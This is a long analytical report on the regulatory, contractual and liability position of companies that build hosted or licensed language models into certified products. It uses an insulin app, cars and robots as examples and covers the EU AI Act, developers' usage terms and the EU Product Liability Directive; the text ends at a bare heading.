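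### A worked example with twelve months' notice

Suppose a company sells an insulin app in which a hosted language model records what patients report and a fixed calculator sets the dose. The FDA cleared the app with one pinned version of the model, and the change control plan does not cover replacing that version. The model's developer announces that it will retire the version in twelve months, which is more notice than OpenAI or Anthropic promises.

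The manufacturer should first run its full test set on the old version and save the answers, because it can't generate them after the shutdown. It then runs the same tests on possible replacements. To support the earlier claim about wrong facts, a replacement must again handle 30,000 reports without an error, or about 47,000 with one error. If the engineers rewrite the model's instructions after finding an error, they have a new configuration and must restart the count, preferably with fresh reports.

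A replacement model may not accept the old model's settings. Newer Claude models reject any non-default value for temperature, a setting that controls the randomness in an answer. A manufacturer that used a low temperature to keep answers consistent would have to run each test several times to measure how much the answers now vary. If the new model also words its questions differently, the manufacturer may need to repeat its studies with patients. Four or five months is a reasonable allowance for all this work.

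The manufacturer next decides whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It should plan for a new 510(k), because a wrong fact from the model can produce a wrong dose even though the calculator and its limits have not changed. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer's answers. An application in month five might bring a decision by month nine or ten, leaving two months to update the app and watch for problems while the old version still works.

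Sixty days' notice is too short to replace the model through a new FDA application, because the FDA's review alone could take longer. Six months' notice would leave about three months for testing, paperwork and installation. The manufacturer can protect itself by starting work on a replacement as soon as the first version goes on sale. It could also use the new application to request a change control plan for the next replacement.

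The manufacturer will need a **fallback** if the new model fails its tests or the FDA has not decided in time. Without one, it may have to withdraw a working medical product because the developer shut down the old model. The simplest fallback is a form where patients enter their readings and symptoms, which go to the same calculator. The manufacturer should include this form in the original application so that it doesn't need approval in an emergency. The app must also tell the patient what to do when a request fails, instead of showing an old dose as if it were new.

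The same twelve months look different if the manufacturer holds the weights.

| Question | Hosted access | Licensed weights held by the integrator |
|---|---|---|
| What happens on the retirement date? | Requests fail or go to another model | The app keeps working if the licence continues |
| Who sets the timetable? | The developer or cloud company | Mostly the manufacturer |
| Can it compare versions later? | Only with saved answers | Yes, by running both |
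| Can it go back to the old version? | Only until the shutdown | Yes |
| Who repairs the model? | The developer, possibly without notice | The manufacturer, with or without the developer's help |
| What will eventually force a change? | The retirement | Old hardware, unrepaired flaws or the end of the licence |

Openly published weights offer this protection only to those who run their own copy. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* listed OpenAI's two open-weight models among those Snowflake planned to drop from its service. Customers who relied on Snowflake to run the models faced a deadline, while anyone with a downloaded copy could keep using it. Running its own copy costs a manufacturer more, because it needs its own computers and engineers. The most capable models are also often available only as a service.

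### Freezing the model or updating it

Freezing a model keeps the evidence about it valid. Its flaws remain, but the integrator can learn where they are, add checks and warn users. Operating experience with it also accumulates. In the earlier example, a fleet of 1,000 units needed three and a half years without a failure to support a claim of less than one failure in 10 million hours. If the model changes every 15 months, the fleet gathers only about 11 million hours on each version. Even with no failures, that supports a claim of less than one failure in about 3.7 million hours.

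A new version can also bring back an error the old one had stopped making, or fail on cases the integrator had no reason to test. Its average score may rise while it gets worse for one group of patients. An integrator without access to the developer's training records has little basis for predicting where these problems will appear.

One reason to update a model is that the conditions it works in change. Doctors adopt new treatments, cities introduce new road signs, and attackers discover wordings that make a model ignore its instructions. A newer model may also be far better than its predecessor, as Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 was at learning to control new robots. If a manufacturer keeps the weaker model to preserve its certification paperwork, it can cause injuries that a replacement would have prevented, and the manufacturer may have to answer for them in court.

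Freezing the model is the better default between planned replacements, because integrators can make many repairs without changing it. They can add a new insulin to an ordinary database, or block a newly discovered attack with a filter. But a product meant to last fifteen years needs, from the start, a budget and a procedure for replacing its model.

A model is easiest to replace where a simple component enforces safety. If a speed limiter works regardless of the language model's output, a carmaker can change models without re-examining the evidence for the limiter. Replacement is hardest where the product relies on the model's judgement to operate safely, as in a driverless car, because the carmaker has to rebuild most of its safety case, while leaving a flaw in place could kill someone. The carmaker could first run the new version in its cars without letting it control them, compare its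 decisions with the old version's, and investigate the differences before switching over. This requires both versions to work at the same time, which is a good reason for the carmaker to hold the weights.

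## What the EU AI Act requires of the developer and the product maker

The EU's AI Act places duties directly on the company that trained the model, which most of the sector rules described so far do not. It also regulates companies that sell high-risk AI systems. For a certified product, the seller is usually the integrator. The Act calls both the developer and the integrator "providers". The developer's duties already apply. The integrator's duties start in August 2028 for products such as medical devices, but for cars, aircraft and machinery they apply only through each sector's own law.

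### Two sets of duties

Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many systems. Its developer must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to companies that want to build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If training took more than 10^25 computing operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then also evaluate the model, reduce the risk and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

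An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. The insulin app meets both conditions because it is a medical device in class IIb or III. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the Commission interprets the assessment condition broadly in its draft, so more products may qualify than their makers assumed.

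The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, keep logs, make human oversight possible, show that it is accurate and robust, and monitor it after sale. The data used to train and test the system must also meet quality criteria.

### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed changing the Act in November 2025, before most of these duties had begun. Standards and national authorities were behind schedule, so its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) would have linked the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards. Parliament and the Council settled on fixed dates instead, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

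The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment. For AI in regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

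If a manufacturer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a product type before the start date, it can keep selling that type without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A product built on a hosted model may not benefit for long, because the developer may retire that version of the model within two years, and replacing it would probably count as a significant change. For example, an insulin app first sold in June 2028 might have to comply in full by the end of 2029.

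The Omnibus left the duties of model developers unchanged. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* (2026) notes that these duties have applied since 2 August 2025 and that the AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models on the market before August 2025, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and OpenAI plans to retire GPT-4.1 by then.

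In December 2026 the AI Office can therefore fine a developer that fails to give integrators the required documentation. No authority can yet fine anyone for lacking the supplier agreement described below, because the high-risk rules that require it do not yet apply. The AI Office oversees the models, but national authorities oversee AI systems in regulated products, even if one company built both the model and the system.

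### When the product maker becomes the provider

A company that builds an AI system and sells it under its own name is the system's provider. The maker of the insulin app is therefore a provider, even though it bought the model. Under Article 25, a lift maker that buys a finished camera system to detect people in the doorway also takes on the provider's duties if it sells that system with the lift under its own name.

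According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the Commission's consolidated text, any other company also becomes the provider if it:

- puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards;
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

If a hospital used a general chat assistant to decide which emergency patients to treat first, it would change the assistant's purpose. DLA Piper (2026) explains that in such a case the user defines the intended purpose and so may take on the provider's obligations.

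The original provider then stops being the provider of that system but must help the new provider. Under the Omnibus, this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. However, this duty applies only when another company turns a complete AI system into a high-risk one. A developer that supplies only a model comes under Article 25(4), which has no such list.

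### The supplier agreement under Article 25(4)

Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of supplies and made breaches punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

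Suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the requirement for a written agreement, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models. On a literal reading, a company that downloads the open weights of such a model for an insulin app would need a written agreement with the model's developer, which may not know the company exists.

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) proposes a narrower reading, under which the duty would bind only suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider about the high-risk system. Information would then pass along the chain of contracts. If the app's maker bought the model through a cloud company, the cloud company would sign the agreement and get the information from the developer.

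This reading is more practical than asking an integrator to find and contract with every company in the chain. But Schnurr accepts that Article 25(4) barely addresses suppliers further up, so the cloud company could promise information that the developer won't give it. A developer whose standard terms never mention the product could also argue that it has no contract about that product. The reading favours large suppliers, and companies including Apple and Microsoft supported or gave input to the series in which the paper appeared.

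Schnurr also proposes what suppliers might share for each of the provider's duties:

| Provider's duty | What the developer might share |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Risks it has identified, steps it took to reduce them, the scope of its tests |
| Data quality | Types of data, quality checks, known gaps, results of bias tests |
| Accuracy and robustness | Average performance, how it varies, what makes it worse, known vulnerabilities |
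| Record-keeping | Whether it logs the product's requests, and access to relevant logs |
| Monitoring and incidents | Changes, patches, and incidents in other products that use the same model |

The information about incidents would be particularly valuable because an integrator can't get it by testing its own product. If the same model had confused glucose units in a competitor's app, the developer might be the only company able to warn other integrators.

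A supplier could refuse a request that did not serve a specific duty under the Act. Schnurr suggests that the developer could show very sensitive information to an authority or a trusted third party instead, much like the confidential files the FDA is considering. Article 25(4) provides no separate legal basis for this, although the companies could arrange for a third party by contract. The trade secret protection in Article 25(5) mentions paragraphs 2 and 3 but not paragraph 4, so suppliers under paragraph 4 have to rely on the Act's preamble.

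Companies have had little official help with these questions. The Commission announced guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain in November 2025, and CERRE reported in June 2026 that the AI Office was still developing them. The AI Office may also recommend voluntary model contract terms.

### What Annex XII gives a safety engineer

Article 53(1)(b) requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into an AI system. The documentation must help them understand the model's capabilities and limitations and comply with their own duties under the Act. Annex XII sets the minimum content.

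| Annex XII item | Use to a safety engineer |
|---|---|
| Tasks the model is meant for and suitable types of system | Useful for checking whether the product's use matches, if the description is specific |
| Acceptable use policy and licence | Shows whether the developer permits the use, but gives no evidence of safety |
| Release date, distribution methods and versions of related software | Some help in recording exactly what is in the product |
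| Interaction with outside hardware and software, and tools needed for integration | Useful for designing interfaces and keeping the model away from safety functions |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Helps in choosing a computer, but says little about behaviour |
| Type, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs | Useful for setting limits and writing tests |
| Type and origin of the training, testing and validation data, and how the developer curated them | Potentially the most useful item, but a general summary cannot show that the data covered the product's conditions |

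The annex is closer to an installation guide than a safety manual. It doesn't specifically require error rates, a maximum response time, a list of known failures or advance notice of changes. An integrator could argue that it needs some of this information to understand the model's limitations, but the developer can invoke trade secrets.

Developers produce more informative records for the authorities than for integrators. Annex XI lists what the AI Office can request, including the training methods, the main design choices and the computing power used. For models with systemic risk, it adds evaluation results and a description of adversarial testing. An aviation or medical assessor would ask the integrator for much of this, but Article 53 does not entitle the integrator to it.

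The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Its Model Documentation Form combines both annexes and marks which entries are for integrators and which are only for authorities. Developers that sign the Code's transparency chapter promise to answer integrators' requests for further necessary information, normally within 14 days. An integrator investigating a dangerous answer may find this promise more useful than the form, because the integrator can ask about the specific failure.

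Developers must keep the documentation up to date. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines* says that, under the draft guidelines, a new version of a model requires updated documents. The documents can still arrive with the new version, although the integrator needs them months earlier.

Article 53 has an open-source exemption that differs from the one in Article 25. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and basic information public, do not have to supply the Annex XII documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk. The maker of the insulin app might therefore be entitled to a negotiated agreement with such a developer but not to this documentation.

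### Cars, aircraft and machinery

How much of the Act applies to a product depends on Annex I, which lists EU product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products covered by the laws in Section B, and the Commission is to add the technical requirements to each sector's own rules.

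| Product | Section of Annex I | High-risk duties | Does Article 25(4) apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | A | Directly, from 2 August 2028 | Yes, from the same date |
| Machinery, including industrial robots | B, since 27 July 2026 | Through the Machinery Regulation, by 2 August 2028 | No |
| Cars | B | Through vehicle approval rules, with no fixed date | No |
| Aircraft | B | Through aviation rules, with no fixed date | No |

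Carmakers, aircraft makers and robot makers may never get an equivalent of Article 25(4). When the Commission writes aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take into account Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, which cover matters such as risk management, data and accuracy. The vehicle approval law contains a similar instruction. For machinery, the Omnibus adds the articles on quality management, logs, monitoring and incidents. The integrator will therefore have to meet new requirements, but none of these instructions mentions Article 25 or obliges the developer to help.

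*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) criticises the change for machinery. In its hypothetical example, a forklift's AI fails to recognise a person, so the emergency brake never engages, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The Machinery Regulation could require the forklift's maker to keep logs, but the maker would need a contract with the model's developer to investigate the training data.

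Medical devices could also lose some of the Act's protections. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit the Act's duties because a Section A law already provides equal protection, and Article 25 is among the articles it may limit. Limiting Article 25's duties on suppliers would be hard to justify, because device law requires the manufacturer to control its suppliers but does not require a model's developer to cooperate.

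The developer's duties under Article 53 do not depend on the sector. A carmaker that puts a language model in a voice assistant can ask for the Annex XII documentation, just as the maker of the insulin app can. But Article 53 requires information beyond the annex partly so that integrators can meet their own duties under the AI Act. A carmaker has few of those duties, so its claim to the additional information is weaker.

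A model that only drives may fall outside both sets of duties. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate text, speech, images or video. A model that turns camera images into steering and braking has one broad task and may generate none of these. If it isn't general-purpose, Article 53 does not apply, and because the car comes under Section B, neither does Article 25. Carmakers would then depend on contracts and vehicle approval rules to get evidence about the kind of model for which they need it most.

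### Fine-tuning and the one-third threshold

An integrator that fine-tunes a general-purpose model could in principle become a model provider. Under the July 2025 guidelines, this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Its duties as a model provider would cover only the modification, so it would document its own training and data.

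Few integrators will come close to the threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text). A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, so the threshold would be a third of that, or 2.1 × 10^24. Fine-tuning the whole model on 100 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^19 operations, one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. If the integrator can't find out how much computing power the developer used, it may instead use a threshold of a third of 10^23 operations for an ordinary model, or a third of 10^25 for one with systemic risk. The fine-tuning in this example would still be far below both.

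The threshold spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. A short round of fine-tuning can teach a model to give direct medical advice. If the integrator sells the finished medical device, it must still document the change under the high-risk rules. A robotics company that fine-tunes an open model and sells it to a robot maker could escape both the duties that apply above the threshold and those in Article 25(4), because its fine-tuning falls below the threshold and Article 25(4) does not apply to machinery.

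### When the developer rules out high-risk use

If the provider of a complete AI system clearly specifies that it must not be turned into a high-risk system, the provider does not have to help a company that turns it into one anyway. That company becomes the provider of the high-risk system and must meet the high-risk duties, even if the original provider withholds its documentation.

Article 25(4) contains no such exception for suppliers of models and components. Schnurr argues that these suppliers should be able to exclude high-risk use in their terms, because otherwise they could acquire duties through customers they never meant to serve. The exclusion would not protect a supplier that had a contract about the high-risk system and knowingly accepted that use.

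Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system itself counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. The provider has to state the limits clearly and consistently in all its materials. A ban in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote high-risk uses. For example, a company could not rely on terms forbidding medical diagnosis while its website featured a hospital using the system for that purpose.

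The guidelines are not binding, and this passage concerns complete systems, so it doesn't settle how the Act applies to a developer that supplies only a model. *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

Under the July 2025 guidelines, if a developer clearly rules out any use of its model in the EU and an integrator sells a product containing it there anyway, the integrator also counts as the model's provider. It would then have to document training that another company carried out.

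## What developers' licences and contracts say

Where no law obliges the developer to help, the integrator gets only the help the developer agrees to by contract. Small integrators usually have to accept the developer's standard terms, which limit what customers may build. Some terms prohibit certified products.

### Which products the terms allow

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) contain the clearest ban. They prohibit use in clinical practice, for medical advice, or in any manner "overseen by or requires clearance or approval from a medical device regulatory agency". Google had the same ban in March 2024, and *Gemini API Terms of Service*, a page from the contract-monitoring service ConductAtlas, showed no change up to 21 October 2026. The insulin app therefore cannot use the Gemini API, however good its safeguards are. The ban does not cover models bought directly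 through Google Cloud, which has its own terms for the app's maker to check.

Under a licence condition for robot models in the same document, customers agree to operate their hardware "completely at your own risk" and not to use the models for safety-critical work. Google gives healthcare and transportation as examples, along with any area where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Taken literally, this rules out the packing robot described in the section on machinery, because its arm could hit a worker. The cell builder could argue that the model's work is not safety-critical if a separate scanner stops the arm in time. The builder would be wise to get Google's written agreement to that reading, because the scanner would not stop the arm from damaging goods.

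Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* bans using the openly published model for activities that risk death or bodily harm, including the "operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery". Meta used the same words for Llama 3. The ban probably covers a voice assistant that can change a car's lane, but not one that only changes the music. The clause leaves open whether a small robot arm is "heavy machinery", and it doesn't mention medical devices.

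Meta cannot switch off a downloaded copy, so an integrator could ignore the ban for years without noticing any consequence. But its certified product would still be built on a model it had no right to use for that purpose, which would be hard to explain to a regulator or an insurer. Little is known about how strictly developers enforce such rules. According to Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), only three of ten leading developers then disclosed how they enforced them.

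Anthropic allows all three kinds of product on conditions. Its 2025 policy applied the requirements for high-risk uses only when the model's outputs were consumer-facing, according to Anthropic's *Usage Policy update*. The newest version, announced in Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) and in force since 12 November, also covers hardware that acts on the model's outputs without human approval. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, this includes hardware that can steer a vehicle, move machinery near people or adjust a drug dose. The integrator must meet three conditions:

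- A qualified person can watch the equipment and stop it at any time.
- The equipment stops or holds a safe state when that person intervenes or the connection to Anthropic is lost.
- Any limits on speed, force, dose and the like are "enforced by the equipment or a controller independent of model output".

These conditions amount to confining the model, so an integrator that has already confined it for its safety case has done much of what they require. A humanoid robot would need its own software to stay balanced if the connection failed. A driverless car would need someone to watch it, perhaps remotely, which adds a running cost that a carmaker might not expect from a software licence.

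Under a separate Anthropic rule, a qualified person must review each medical recommendation before it reaches the patient, and the patient must be told that AI helped produce it. An insulin app that shows patients the model's own dosing advice without that review would break the rule, even if the FDA had cleared the app. If the model only records readings and a fixed calculator sets the dose, the app is more likely to comply, because the policy exempts the application of a fixed formula when the model exercises no judgement about the individual.

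OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The sensitive areas include "medical" and "product safety components". The list does not name vehicles or machinery, but a model that controls a car's brakes would presumably count as a safety component. Nobody can review each braking decision in time, so the condition effectively bans this use. Anthropic's condition is easier to meet for such products because it only requires a supervisor who can stop the machine.

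OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) add that the company does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating illness, and make the customer responsible for legal compliance. This does not prohibit such use outright, but a medical device maker that has to justify its choice of supplier would be relying on one that does not intend its services for the device's purpose.

| Terms | Medical devices | Vehicles | Machinery and robots |
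|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini API | Barred | Robot models barred from safety-critical transport; otherwise not mentioned | Robot models allowed, but not for safety-critical work |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Not mentioned in the list of dangerous uses | Barred | Heavy machinery barred |
| Anthropic | Allowed with conditions | Allowed with conditions | Allowed with conditions |
| OpenAI | High-stakes actions need human review | Not named, but safety components need human review | Not named, but safety components need human review |

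### One model under three contracts

An integrator can get access to the same model under different contracts. Anthropic's consumer terms cover its Claude app, and a clause quoted by ConductAtlas requires anyone who breaches them to compensate the company for resulting claims. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover business access and expressly allow businesses to use the model in products for their own customers. A certified product therefore needs the commercial terms or a separately negotiated contract.

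An integrator that buys a model through a cloud company may have contracts with both the cloud company and the developer. In March 2024, customers who used Claude on Google's Vertex platform accepted a separate agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic's Usage Policy applies to all three groups, so an integrator cannot avoid the conditions on physical actions by buying through a reseller.

Preview models carry extra restrictions. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* limit customers to evaluation and testing unless Google permits more in writing, with exceptions for listed models. OpenAI accepts no liability for its beta services and can change them without notice. An integrator that designs a product around a preview model risks the developer never releasing it on better terms.

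### Clauses that decide who bears the cost

An "as is" clause means that the supplier makes no promise about quality beyond what the contract states. Anthropic disclaims any warranty that its outputs are accurate or error-free, or that the service is fit for a particular purpose. In its May 2025 Services Agreement, OpenAI warrants that the service will match its documentation in all material respects, and otherwise provides it "as is". This warranty helps an integrator only if the documentation covers the performance the integrator needs. For example, if the documentation gives no error rate for reading glucose values, a high error rate does not breach the warranty.

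OpenAI and Anthropic both cap most damages at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A newer version of OpenAI's agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, and ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* reports the same cap. Anthropic applies its cap to negligence and strict product liability as well as breach of contract, as far as the law permits. OpenAI makes an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

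Suppose the insulin app produces 100,000 answers a month and its maker pays the developer two cents for each, or $24,000 a year. If a court orders the maker to pay an injured patient $3 million, the maker can recover at most $24,000 from the developer under the cap. It might recover less, because both companies also exclude indirect losses and could argue that compensation paid to a patient is an indirect loss.

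An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's losses from a claim by an outsider. Anthropic and OpenAI both indemnify customers against claims that the service infringes intellectual property, but neither indemnifies them against claims for bodily injury. The intellectual property indemnities also have exceptions for claims that arise from combining the service with other technology, which is what an integrator does.

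The customer's promise in return can be much broader. Under OpenAI's agreement, the customer indemnifies OpenAI against claims related to "Customer Applications", the products built on the model. If the patient sued OpenAI directly, the app's maker would have to pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages. The cap does not apply to indemnities, so there is no limit on what the maker could owe, while OpenAI's liability to the maker is generally limited to a year's fees. The clause contains no exception for an injury the model itself caused, although a court or arbitrator might not enforce it in every case.

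Anthropic asks for less. Its customers indemnify it for claims related to the inputs they provide or to their use of the model in breach of its policies. But "inputs" include everything users send to the model, so a claim about a wrong dose could be related to the glucose readings the patient entered. An integrator negotiating with Anthropic should ask for a narrower definition of "inputs".

These indemnities protect the developer less than they appear to, because a small company that owes $3 million may go bankrupt. The developer would then have to pay the court-ordered damages itself.

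### Audits, changes and suspension

For high-risk devices, the FDA prefers manufacturers to audit the supplier's development methods. OpenAI gives customers an independent audit report once a year on request, but the audit covers OpenAI's security controls, not how it trained or tested the model. Anthropic's commercial terms give customers no right to inspect its development work, but require them to answer its reasonable questions about how they use the service.

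Notice of changes is similarly limited. OpenAI notifies customers if an update "materially reduces the Services functionality". A customer then has five business days to decide whether to end the contract on thirty days' notice. An update that made the model more likely to recommend insulin doses would arguably add functionality, so OpenAI might not have to announce it, even though it could make the app more dangerous.

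Developers change their terms often. Google's *Additional Terms of Service archive* lists 15 versions of the Gemini API terms between May 2023 and October 2025, about one every two months. Anthropic can change its commercial terms with 30 days' notice. If a developer rewrites a usage policy, an integrator may need to redesign a product that complied with the licence when the regulator approved it. The integrator therefore has to monitor the licence as well as the model.

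Suspension is the most abrupt of these risks. Anthropic can suspend a customer's access if it reasonably believes that the customer or any of its users is breaking the rules, or that serving the customer is illegal or would materially increase Anthropic's costs. It accepts no liability for the consequences. In principle, one patient who tried to misuse the insulin app could cause every other patient to lose it. OpenAI first asks the customer to suspend an offending user, but can cut off the whole service without warning in a security emergency. Anthropic can also end the contract for any reason on 30 days' notice, half the notice it promises before retiring a model.

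### What a car-parts supplier signs

Carmakers expect very different promises from the supplier of a brake controller. Contracts vary and most are confidential, but a purchasing contract and its quality agreement commonly cover the points below. The development interface agreement described earlier divides the safety work.

| Subject | Common terms for a safety-critical car part | Standard business terms for a hosted model |
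|---|---|---|
| Quality | The part meets an agreed specification | OpenAI: the service matches its documentation. Anthropic: no warranty of performance |
| Injuries and recalls | The supplier contributes if its part was at fault | No indemnity for injury, and a cap of one year's fees on most other claims |
| Audit | The carmaker can inspect the plant and its records | OpenAI: a yearly security report. Anthropic: no right to inspect development |
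| Changes | The supplier needs approval before changing the part or how it makes it | OpenAI: notice of a material loss of functionality |
| End of supply | Long notice, with spare parts for years afterwards | Anthropic: 30 days' notice to end the contract |

The brake supplier can agree to this because it designed the part for a known use and charges for the risk. It also needs the carmaker's business more than a large model developer needs any one integrator. Wayve, which sells driving models to carmakers, is closer to the brake supplier's position, so its contracts may look more like those in the middle column.

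### What a contract cannot change

A contract moves costs only between the companies that sign it. The insulin app's maker must still satisfy the FDA, even if the developer has agreed to pay for every failure. The patient has signed nothing with the developer, so the liability cap between the two companies does not limit what the patient can claim from either of them. Anthropic applies its limits only "to the maximum extent permitted by applicable law", so other rules can override them. The law can also add to standard terms. From August 2028, for example, the AI Act will require written agreements for high-risk medical devices.

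Other integrators may also learn little from disputes about these clauses. OpenAI and Anthropic both send disputes to arbitration, which is usually private, so a ruling on whether an unannounced model change breached the contract might never become public.

### Who should carry the risk

Developers have a reasonable case for limiting their liability. They sell the same model to thousands of customers and cannot foresee what each will build. Their prices also don't cover the risk. If the insulin app caused one $3 million injury in every ten million answers, the expected cost would be 30 cents per answer, or 15 times the two cents the developer receives. The integrator chose the use, added the safeguards and set the price of the finished product, so it is better able to charge patients or hospitals for the risk.

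Integrators can object that they bear the risk of a model they can test only from outside. They cannot check its training records or stop the developer from changing it without notice. Making the integrator pay for every injury gives it good reason to test carefully, but gives the developer less financial reason to warn it about faults.

The developers' argument is strongest when a customer signs up on a web page and never describes its product, and weaker once the developer knows how the model will be used. OpenAI can grant exceptions to its restrictions after reviewing the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards, and may require written terms. If OpenAI approved a medical product this way, it could hardly claim that it had not foreseen medical use. A fair contract might then leave the integrator responsible for the product's design and set a higher cap on the developer's liability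 for failures that only the developer can prevent, such as changing a pinned model without notice.

There is little public evidence of such bargains. Anthropic may tailor its use restrictions for some government customers, and OpenAI describes its exceptions for national security work. These arrangements concern what the customer may do with the model and do not show who would pay for an injury. Only outlines of the Nissan and Wayve agreements are public.

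Insurance can cover some of the losses that the developer refuses to cover. An insurer that pays the patient can usually try to recover the money from others who were at fault, but if it relies on the app maker's contract with the developer, the contract's liability cap applies to the insurer too. The insurer therefore has reason to ask about that contract before setting a premium. It will also want to know how often the product fails, but a record from one version of a model is little help in predicting failures with the next.

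Some insurers exclude AI from their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, and the broadest removes cover for bodily injury. An integrator's general liability policy may therefore not cover the part of the product most likely to be disputed. Other insurers sell specialised cover. Munich Re has insured companies against poorly performing AI models since 2018, relying on evidence of how the model performs. An integrator with a pinned version and a large set of independent test results can offer such an insurer some evidence, even without the developer's files.

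## Who pays when the product injures someone

The contract between integrator and developer doesn't bind an injured person, who can sue either company under liability law. New EU rules make both liable if a defective model made the product defective. In the United States, the outcome depends on state law, on how closely the developer worked with the integrator and, for medical devices, on how the FDA authorized the product.

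### What the EU Product Liability Directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It covers products first sold or put into service after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May 2026 from 9 December). Older products stay under the old rules. However, a software update that substantially modifies a product counts as a new release, so a robot sold in 2025 could come under the Directive when its maker replaces the model.

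Under the Directive, a claimant must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the maker presented the product, its foreseeable use and misuse, and whether it can continue to learn. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a robot maker gains little by listing every mistake its model might make. A better model released later does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective.

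Only people, not companies, can claim under the Directive. They can claim for death, injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of private data. If the packing robot breaks a worker's arm and crushes a pallet of the factory's goods, the worker can claim under the Directive but the factory can't.

Software is a product under the Directive, whether it runs on the device or in the cloud. The Directive treats software developers, including providers of AI systems, as manufacturers, but it does not mention AI models. A model's weights still seem to count as a component, which can be any item, tangible or intangible, that a manufacturer builds into a product. A developer could argue instead that the weights are only information, which the Directive does not count as a product, but that argument seems weaker. A hosted model could also count as a "related service",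 a digital service without which the product cannot perform one of its functions. One of the Directive's examples is a voice assistant that controls other products.

### Claims against the integrator and the developer

The integrator is liable for the whole product, including any defective component it built in. The developer is liable too if its model was defective and made the product defective. When both are liable, the injured person can collect the full amount from either, which matters if the integrator goes bankrupt. If the developer is based outside the EU, the person can also claim from its importer or authorised representative.

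A general-purpose model is harder to prove defective than the product that contains it. A home robot that drops a hot pan on somebody's foot is plainly unsafe. The model that wrongly judged the pan to be on the table may be right 99 times in 100, and the public may not be entitled to expect more of a model sold for any task. If a court found only the robot defective, for example because it had no sensor to confirm that the pan was resting on something, the model's developer would owe nothing.

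Even the maker of a defective component escapes liability if it proves that the product's defect came from the product's design or from the product maker's instructions. A model developer could argue that a properly designed robot would have had the extra sensor, though this would be less convincing if the developer's own engineers had advised leaving it out. A developer could point to the robot maker's instructions if the robot maker had asked it to fine-tune the model to refuse fewer requests.

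Another defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the company itself knew. If a flaw appeared only in the developer's confidential test results, the integrator could argue that this knowledge was not accessible, but the developer could hardly do so. Member states may exclude this defence, and the law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to do so.

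### Liability for updates

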